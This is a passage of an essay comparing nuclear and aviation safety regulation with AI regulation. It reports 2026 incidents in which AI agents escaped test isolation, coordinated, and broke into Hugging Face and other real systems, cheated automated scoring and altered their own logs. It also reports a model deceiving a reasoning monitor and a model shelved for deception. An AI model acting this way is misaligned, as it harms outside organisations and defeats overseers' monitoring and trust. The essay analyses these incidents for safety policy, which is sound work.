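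The estimate of 1,100 deaths is uncertain too. Researchers cannot identify the people whom the extra pollution killed, so they calculate the deaths from studies that link pollution to death rates. Many such calculations assume, much like LNT, that small amounts of pollution add small risks with no safe threshold. Rejecting that reasoning for radiation but accepting it without question for soot would be inconsistent, although the evidence on soot at everyday levels is stronger.

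Germany also shut down working reactors for political reasons. Deaths caused by safety rules that discourage new reactors are harder to estimate, because researchers have to guess how many more reactors companies would have built under looser rules and which power stations those reactors would have replaced. If poor management would have made a reactor too expensive anyway, the regulator is not to blame for the coal that people burned instead.

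### Regulators who were too lax

Japan's parliament set up an independent commission, chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, to investigate the Fukushima accident. Its 2012 report called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

The commission found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's grounds could cut off all its power. TEPCO did not fix the problem, and the regulator did not require it to. In 1993 another government safety body considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power, and it asked the companies to write the justification for not requiring this.

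Japan's regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so Japan still had the conflict of interest that the United States had tried to remove in 1974. The commission also found that TEPCO feared new safety rules would interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. Japan replaced the regulator with a more independent one in September 2012.

Operators' decisions mattered as well as regulation. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and had the same regulator, but its operator, a different company, had built on higher ground, and the reactors shut down safely. Still, regulators exist partly to guard against less careful companies, and this one failed to do that with TEPCO.

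The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group that has pressed for stricter nuclear safety since the 1970s, thinks the NRC is now too lax. After the NRC allowed a company to build four small reactors beside a chemical plant in Seadrift, Texas, the group called the agency "broken" in its statement *Approval of Construction of Four Containment-Free Reactors*. The reactors have no conventional containment building and rely instead on ceramic layers around each grain of fuel to hold in radioactive material.

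That may work well, because a barrier around each grain does not depend on pumps or operators. However, no company has much experience running this kind of reactor commercially, so Downer's argument about design stability applies more to it than to a new version of an old reactor.

### The overhaul ordered in May 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025. It gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations and required it to balance safety against the benefits of nuclear energy for the economy and national security, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The order also required the NRC to decide within 18 months on applications to build and operate new reactors. The goal is to increase American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050.

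Another order, from February 2025, requires the NRC to submit its rules to a White House office, which can review the important ones. The office had not previously reviewed independent agencies' rules, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker* (2026). The NRC is still separate from the Department of Energy, but the two orders bring back some of the pressure to promote nuclear power that Congress tried to remove in 1974.

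In March 2026 NRC officials expected to have the new rules ready by the deadline of 23 November, as reported in the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). They missed it for most of the major ones. By September the agency had scheduled 15 of the order's rules for after the deadline, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). In early December the main changes stood as follows:

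| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| More flexible mandatory hearings | In force since 15 May 2026 |
| Use of data from government demonstration reactors | Final rule announced 22 October 2026 |
| Faster hearings on contested applications | Final rule announced 30 October 2026 |
| Fewer reviews by the outside safety panel | Direct final rule announced 12 November 2026 |
| New security rules | Proposed, due 12 January 2027 |
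| End of ALARA | Proposed, due 17 February 2027 |
| New rules on licensing, oversight and sites | Proposed, due 26 February 2027 |

The October rules mostly change procedure. Hearings on contested applications often took years, but the NRC now aims to finish most in about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will begin before the staff finish their technical review. The NRC did not change the safety standards applicants must meet.

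Companies can also use test results from reactors built for the Department of Energy or the Department of War, but must explain how their own design, site and hazards differ (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)). This condition is sensible because a demonstration reactor's record is only useful if the commercial reactor is similar. The rule could even give regulators operating experience in place of some calculations.

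The change to the safety panel is more worrying. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the panel will concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies and other important safety issues. The panel's chairman supports the rule, and experts' time is limited. But the reactors at Fukushima were an old and familiar design, and the danger came from the site and the position of the backup generators, which a panel looking for new technology might not examine.

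The NRC has also set an expiry date for its rule that designers must assess what would happen if a large aircraft hit a new reactor. The rule will end on 8 April 2027 unless the agency extends it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026). Critical public comments had delayed the decision. The Japanese commission thought that related American precautions, introduced after the 11 September 2001 attacks, might have prevented the Fukushima accident if Japan's regulator had passed them on to TEPCO.

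### The dispute over ALARA

The order directed the NRC to reconsider both LNT and ALARA. The agency kept LNT because it found no alternative that scientists broadly accept. According to an analysis it cited, a safe threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 1 rem, well below the annual limit of 5 rem for workers. But the agency proposed to drop ALARA and instead require specific precautions that become stricter as doses approach the limit.

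Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, has compared ALARA to adding a second rule to a road that already has a speed limit of 55 miles per hour (Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026)). He says the NRC is "just removing the ambiguity", not lowering its standards (McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026)). He expects few changes at existing plants but thinks clearer rules will help companies design new reactors faster.

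The proposal allows some flexibility in the dose limits. A worker could exceed some annual limits if their total dose over several years stayed low enough. Companies could also ask for higher limits for members of the public in particular cases.

The Union of Concerned Scientists accuses the NRC of bending to political pressure, and points out that the agency confirmed the science behind LNT while weakening the protections based on it (*NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, 2026). Katy Huff, a nuclear engineer who ran the Department of Energy's nuclear office under President Biden, objects that the NRC has rushed the public comments and needs better data. She does not think weaker rules will speed up nuclear power without new evidence to support them (American Nuclear Society, *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations*, 2026).

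Someone who thinks that tiny doses do some harm but cost too much to avoid can consistently accept LNT and still drop ALARA. The NRC could have made that argument by setting a maximum amount to spend per death prevented, which would have given ALARA the stopping point it lacked. Instead, it would stop requiring some dose reductions that are worth their cost. Whether anyone is harmed depends on how many companies voluntarily keep their present practices. The change is estimated to save less than $10 million a year, so it is unlikely to lower the price of electricity much.

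### Two lessons for AI

Some people conclude from this history that strict AI regulation would do more harm than good. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, makes this argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He regards the failure to build more nuclear power as a catastrophic mistake, blames it on excessive caution, and argues that slowing AI will also cause deaths.

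The argument works for nuclear power because the worst accidents have been limited. In the German example, even a very pessimistic estimate of accident deaths was much lower than the estimate of deaths from pollution. The result could be different if the worst case were human extinction. Suppose delaying AI by a year would cause a million deaths because new medicines would arrive later. A catastrophe that killed all eight billion people alive would kill 8,000 times as many. The delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it reduced the chance of that catastrophe by more than one in 8,000.

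This does not justify every delay. If a year of extra paperwork left the chance of catastrophe unchanged, it would lead to a million deaths and save nobody. Someone who thinks AI could cause extinction still has to show that a particular rule would make extinction less likely. The history of nuclear power cannot support the opposite view, that AI could not cause extinction, because that is a claim about AI.

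Fukushima suggests that AI regulators should be independent of the companies they oversee and of officials whose job is to promote the industry. A regulator that depends on a company for information, or hopes the company's products will succeed, may accept weak reasons for ignoring a danger. The NRC's recent history shows that a government that wants faster construction can also pressure a regulator, so independence from companies is not enough.

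This lesson assumes that someone can recognise the worst case before it happens. TEPCO and its regulator had years of warning about the tsunami, and a stricter regulator could have ordered the company to build higher walls or move the generators. With advanced AI, an independent regulator might find that neither it nor the company knows what the system can do. It would then need the power to stop the company from using such a system, even without proof that it is dangerous. Without a standard for deciding when the evidence was good enough, that power would have the same flaw as ALARA, because the regulator could keep asking for more safety work indefinitely.

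## The safety record of AI so far

AI already has a safety record. Driverless cars have a crash rate that anyone can compare with that of human drivers. The record for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is a list of incidents, most of which became public in 2026.

### Driverless cars

By the end of June 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares its crashes over that distance with those of human drivers in the same five urban areas:

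| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo's cars were in about 180 crashes that injured someone, including those that were another driver's fault. At human drivers' rate, they would have been in about 1,020.

Waymo counts its own crashes from reports that it must file with the federal road safety regulator, and estimates the human crash rate from police records and traffic counts. People crash more often in dense neighbourhoods, so Waymo gives more weight in the comparison to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate to include the roughly 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

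Other differences are harder to correct. The traffic counts are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the higher crash rate late at night. The cities get little snow. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would probably compare better with Waymo. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

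Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that car insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the exception was Austin, where Waymo's cars crashed more often than people did. Waymo's own figures for Austin, which run to June 2026 and count only crashes with injuries, show a reduction of 84%. The cars may have improved there, or the earlier crashes may have been mostly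 minor.

Even 271 million miles of driving is too little to conclude much about deaths. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had about three over that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 5% chance of no deaths, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways, where the company has had problems. California barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Its cars continued to provide more than half a million rides a week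 on city streets. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

This looks much like aviation. The cars resemble one another and drive the same streets every day, so service experience accumulates quickly. The law requires the company to report crashes, and a regulator can take the cars off a road before anyone dies there. The freeway failures also show the limits of such a record, since millions of ordinary city miles did little to help predict what the cars would do at a roadblock.

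### Frontier models in other people's systems

Frontier models fit the pattern less well. The most serious incident so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by themselves using computer tools, could hack. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions, entered Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network.

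In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 22% that none of its models had ever solved. A few agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, but the others carried on without them.

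Anthropic then searched its own tests and found four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems. In each case, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. The four models behaved differently, as Anthropic described in September:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed.
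- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and attacked it.
- An unreleased research model broke into a company's system but stopped when it realised that the system was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers milder cases from tests and from the company's own everyday use of Claude. It describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around restrictions on data that required a fee or a password-like token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

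In September OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did not meet the company's standards in tests of whether it behaves as intended. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). This is the one case in which the company caught the problem before the model did any known harm.

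### How long the companies took to notice

An air crash is hard to miss, and investigators can usually start within a day. AI companies took much longer to learn what their models had done:

| Incident | When it happened | When the company understood it |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January 2026 | August |
| Three other Claude models do the same | April at the earliest | 24 July |
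| OpenAI's agents first exchange messages and get online | May | July |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July |

OpenAI had several chances to act sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what those messages meant. United Airlines made a similar mistake in 1974, when it warned only its own pilots about the ridge in Virginia. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

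OpenAI already had software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these tests. When the company later ran the current version on the records, it found that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

Anthropic might not have found its incidents without OpenAI's disclosure. It began looking two days later, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into a real organization, or about one in 23,500. Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. The search missed a batch of records, so the January incident was found only in August, while staff were gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records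 and found nothing else as serious.

One of the forms in the October cases was a false tip that Claude sent in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam. They later called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

These delays weaken any argument from a clean record. The rule of three is valid only if someone would have noticed any failure. That is a safe assumption for an airliner, but until July 2026 Anthropic could have truthfully reported that it knew of no such break-ins.

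### Who investigated

In the United States, the NTSB decides what to examine after a plane crash and can demand evidence. No public body has that role for AI, so OpenAI invited METR. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company. They took no payment but accepted computing credits worth about $400,000 for their experiments.

OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warnings in May and the later takeover of part of OpenAI's own network. The company's response was also outside the scope, although air crash investigators would certainly have asked why nobody acted on the warnings. The records were so long that METR relied on AI models to read most of them, and it described these models as often unreliable.

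METR was unusually frank about its dependence on good relations with AI companies. It worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. METR wrote that this concern had affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions. An investigator that needs a company's permission to return cannot be as independent as the NTSB, however honest its staff are.

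The investigation was still useful because it corrected the explanation. The initial story, which The Decoder reported, was that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. METR found that they had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so they could make their cheating look legitimate. Some also altered parts of the records of their own actions. Such concealment is more worrying than looking up answers, and it needs a different remedy. A wrong guess about the cause can leave the danger in place, as de Havilland found with the Comet in 1954.

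Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgment in September. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, the copies were much more likely to conclude the systems were real. Anthropic decided that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs. It has since agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to employees and to records outside the dates of the incidents.

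### What outsiders are allowed to read

The companies have published a good deal, but with gaps. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face is 37 pages long, and METR's is 91. Anthropic released the full record of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could analyse it. However, Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the instructions it gave the agents, and that Hugging Face's own report contained more technical evidence. In its October report, Anthropic did not name any of the organizations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

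The biggest gap is in a different kind of report, METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews, saw internal data and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did this because the material could help other developers go faster.

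METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that it had relied on evidence the public could not see. Under earlier terms, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it removed nothing. The newer terms are better, but readers still have to take METR's word for its conclusions.

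Public crash reports let other people dispute the investigators' findings. After the 1908 crash that killed Thomas Selfridge, the Wright brothers disagreed with the Army's investigator about the cause and guarded against both possibilities. By contrast, nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check the redacted evidence.

The comparison is a little unfair because METR was not investigating an accident, and aircraft makers also keep design data from their competitors. But the FAA can see that data and refuse to certify the aircraft, while METR can only publish its opinion. More importantly, a report on how metal cracks around a rivet helps a rival build a safer aircraft but not a much faster one, whereas evidence about how AI speeds up research may help a rival speed up its own. Anthropic's reason for secrecy could therefore be sincere, even though it is also convenient.

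Secrecy can still mislead people. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave an estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Someone who read only the public version would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic did.

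Companies have been quicker to share news of the incidents themselves. Anthropic began its search within days of OpenAI's announcement, then urged other companies to check their own tests. METR (2026) also made an initial scan of its tests and found no sign that agents had attacked anyone outside. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR has also proposed that companies keep systematic logs of such behaviour and open the worst cases to independent investigators. Aviation has had a similar system since 1976, when NASA began collecting pilots' reports, but NASA can protect the people who report, and nobody yet offers AI companies or their staff the same protection.

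### Whether the fixes worked

OpenAI's first repair failed within days. After its agents overloaded an internal service in early July, the company blocked one of their routes, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and get online, and three days later they had gained access to Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had treated the problem as a security hole, and fixing it did not change the models' tendency to look for others.

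The second response went much further. OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models and kept its largest planned run on hold. It now isolates tests more strictly and monitors the reasoning of its strongest models whenever they use tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in the public version of ChatGPT made a model over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in the same kind of test.

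Anthropic also has some evidence of improvement. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. That rate is still very high. The newer models acted only after stating that the situation was simulated, which was true in this case. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the behaviour. Accident investigators sometimes fail to find one too, but without knowing the cause, Anthropic can't be sure that a new model won't behave the same way.

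Anthropic also tested new monitoring software on the old incidents. One type, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's arguments that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too. This is a common-cause failure. A monitor is a form of redundancy, but it is much less useful if the same error can mislead both it and the model. Other safeguards would have caught the incident, including a system that blocks dangerous actions as they happen.

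In October, Anthropic took the simplest precaution and cut off live web access for its internal tests (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). This protects outsiders during testing, but it cannot be a general solution because customers want to use Claude on the internet. It also makes tests less realistic. Earlier, on 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident in a test where it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

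OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company will sometimes accept a commercial loss for safety. But OpenAI chose the tests, judged the results and made the decision itself. No law required any of this, whereas an aircraft maker can't sell an airliner without type certification. OpenAI introduced a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Cheap warnings or repeated failures

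An optimist can point out that these incidents did little harm and that companies learned from them. No deaths or injuries have been reported, and the stolen data was limited. In response, at least two leading companies searched their records, tightened their tests and changed how they train models, and one of them held back a product. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". Engineers in early aviation, by contrast, learned from accidents that killed many people. If most AI failures are like these, engineers can correct them while the harm is still small, much as airlines learn from near misses.

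A pessimist will reply that the warnings did not stop the failures. Claude had broken into outside systems in January and again from April, months before anyone at Anthropic knew. OpenAI had a major incident in July, after its staff had seen the first signs in May. OpenAI says its models have cheated in more complex ways as they have become more capable, and Anthropic says monitoring gets harder as models advance. The models are also improving faster than before. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), read METR's November findings as a sign that "we are running out of time". Airlines could apply the lessons of one crash to the same aircraft for decades, but a lesson about Mythos 5 may not apply to the model that replaces it.

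The companies' responses are good evidence for the optimist, because they were fast and costly by the standards of most industries. They show that people at these companies will act on a failure they know about. The pessimist has the stronger argument about whether they will discover failures in the first place, since what Anthropic found depended so much on luck and a rival's announcement.

Neither side can show whether frontier models are becoming safer, because nobody publishes a failure rate for them as Waymo does for its cars. A growing list of incidents could mean that companies are looking harder or using more agents. If a company found four break-ins in 100,000 test runs one year and eight in a million runs the next, the number of incidents would have doubled, but the rate would have fallen by 80%. To measure the trend, outsiders would need to know how many agents each company runs,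 for how long, with what access, and how thoroughly it checks them.

A falling failure rate would also be less reassuring for AI than for cars. The worst robotaxi crash next year will probably be about as bad as the worst one this year, so fewer crashes mean less harm. But a more capable AI model can do more damage each time it fails. If failures became one-fifth as common while the average harm from each grew tenfold, the total risk from the same amount of use would double.

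## Aircraft certification as a model for AI

Some AI executives now want something like type certification for their industry, and the most detailed proposals come from Dario Amodei and his company, Anthropic.

### The June 2026 proposal

The plan Amodei published in June would require qualified outsiders to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. Before June, Anthropic had mainly supported laws such as California's SB 53, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

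Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes more detailed rules. They would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps) and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The developer would publish a report on its risks every six months. An outside evaluator would read the full version, test the developer's most capable models and publish a review. The developer would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of discovering it.

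Computing is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves each year. After four years, developers could use one-sixteenth of the computing to match a model that is at the threshold today, and the rules would not cover the new model. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and suggests that a threshold based on what models can do may eventually make more sense.

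The larger difference from aviation is in the regulator's power to refuse approval. The FAA can refuse a certificate because its own engineers are not satisfied. Under one of several options Anthropic offers lawmakers, the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. It could step in only if a company skipped a required report, used an unsuitable evaluator or gave the evaluator too little time or access, or if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk. This would protect companies from a government that wanted to punish them for political reasons, but it would also prevent the agency from stepping in because it thought an evaluator was wrong to find no significant risk.

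### The leaked draft

In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's controls. AI companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

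Safety advocates disliked the draft. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and the court would give no special weight to the department's opinion or the evaluator's. The draft required the court to consider the harm from blocking the model but not the harm from leaving it in use. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

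Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He also promised to revise the part that would override state laws. Still, the draft was far from FAA-style certification. It let companies shop around for a lenient evaluator, which Anthropic had proposed to prevent in June by rating evaluators and assigning the best ones to companies at random.

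### The November additions

On 30 November, Amodei asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits, and pacing the development of the strongest models. He now wants the government to be able to block training as well as releases, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

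The power over training matters because the break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its models, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. The FAA has a similar power, since a manufacturer needs its permission to fly a prototype. But a prototype aircraft mainly endangers its crew and the people beneath it, while an AI model under test can reach computers anywhere if someone leaves a connection open.

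Embedded evaluators would work inside an AI company with much the same access as employees. Amodei first proposed them in September and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. The NRC's inspectors, who work full time at nuclear plants, are another precedent. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose large fines. He doubts that an evaluator with a desk at Anthropic would stay independent if Anthropic's funders paid the salary, or would keep evaluating if Anthropic offered a job at several times the pay. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and its client Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts.

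The objection is weaker against the November plan, because Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators. Legislation could also settle where their pay comes from, for example a common fund that all the companies contribute to, as Anthropic suggested in June. However, it could not easily stop evaluators from taking better-paid jobs at the companies they had checked.

The speed limit is meant to prevent runaway recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, which then do the same even faster. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

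Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even if AI went through six more generations before becoming dangerously capable, which he considers optimistic, waiting 14 days per generation would add only 84 days. The legal version would add 12 to 18 months, which is much more useful but still short by aviation's standards. Anthropic took about seven months to discover that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems, so even a 90-day wait might end before the company knew what its model had done. Anthropic's searches have improved since then, and a wait would give the company more reason to search early.

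| Proposal for AI | Nearest equivalent in aviation | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests before release | Type certification | Aviation has detailed standards to test against |
| Power to reverse a release | Grounding a fleet | Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded |
| Embedded evaluators | Manufacturers' employees who check designs for the FAA | The evaluators would not work for the company |
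| Power to block training | Permission to fly a prototype | A prototype endangers fewer people |
| Wait before a model helps build the next | None | Aircraft do not design their successors |

None of this is law. The leading companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House in September, and VandeHei and Allen found no new legislation or real enforcement by early December.

### The charge of regulatory capture

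David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped regulation to its own advantage. He argues that large AI companies can afford the fixed costs of audits and assessments, while the many businesses that build small custom models can't.

This is a reasonable worry about rules in general, since a $10 million audit is trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue and ruinous for one with $5 million. But the June thresholds would exempt smaller companies like the second until they grew enough to challenge the leaders. The rules could still protect Anthropic from new rivals, though a rival spending $1 billion a year on research could presumably afford an evaluator.

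Amodei's motives don't show whether the rules are good. American aviation companies asked for federal regulation in the 1920s because they expected to profit from it, and the rules still helped make flying safer. Regulatory capture can also produce rules that are too weak. Hashim complained that the leaked draft would protect Anthropic from the government, while Sacks complains that the later plan would protect it from competitors. A company could seek both kinds of protection, but a weaker bill would do little to address Hashim's complaint, and a stronger one would do little to address Sacks's.

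In November Amodei moved closer to the first group of critics. He wrote that any federal bill should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who had attacked the October draft, strongly agreed on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

### Tests that do not exist yet

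A regulator also needs standards to test against. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, examined a rival plan from OpenAI. Under that plan, a federal centre would evaluate models before release but could not block them. Khan found that the most important requirements depend on methods that nobody has developed. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement, and no established group of certified assessors. OpenAI would have the centre develop the methods later, together with the companies it evaluates.

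Most of this applies to Amodei's plan too, because loss of control and automated research are two of the four dangers he names. Anthropic says that no mature system of independent evaluators exists yet. Amodei would also give an agency the power to block a model, which makes the lack of agreed tests more serious, because a company could challenge any refusal as arbitrary.

Khan also worries that if Congress overrides state laws at once but the federal tests take years to develop, neither will be in effect in the meantime. As an example of such delay, she cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. She suggests the government could do the testing itself, since there are only about five leading developers.

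The Aeronautics Branch began certifying aircraft in 1927, before its inspection methods were mature. Four years later, a Fokker lost a wing because glue inside it had failed where inspectors could not see it. Early certification was still useful because it kept out the worst aircraft and created an agency that could learn from experience. A young AI agency could be useful in the same way, as long as nobody treated its approval as proof that a model was safe. The comparison helps less with the most dangerous models, because the Aeronautics Branch could improve its inspections after the Fokker crash, while an AI agency might not get that chance after a disaster.

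### The Boeing 737 MAX

Despite decades of experience certifying airliners, the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX with a fatal flaw. It approved the first version on 8 March 2017. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) explains that the agency did so by amending an old certificate, because the MAX was the twelfth variation on a design from 1967.

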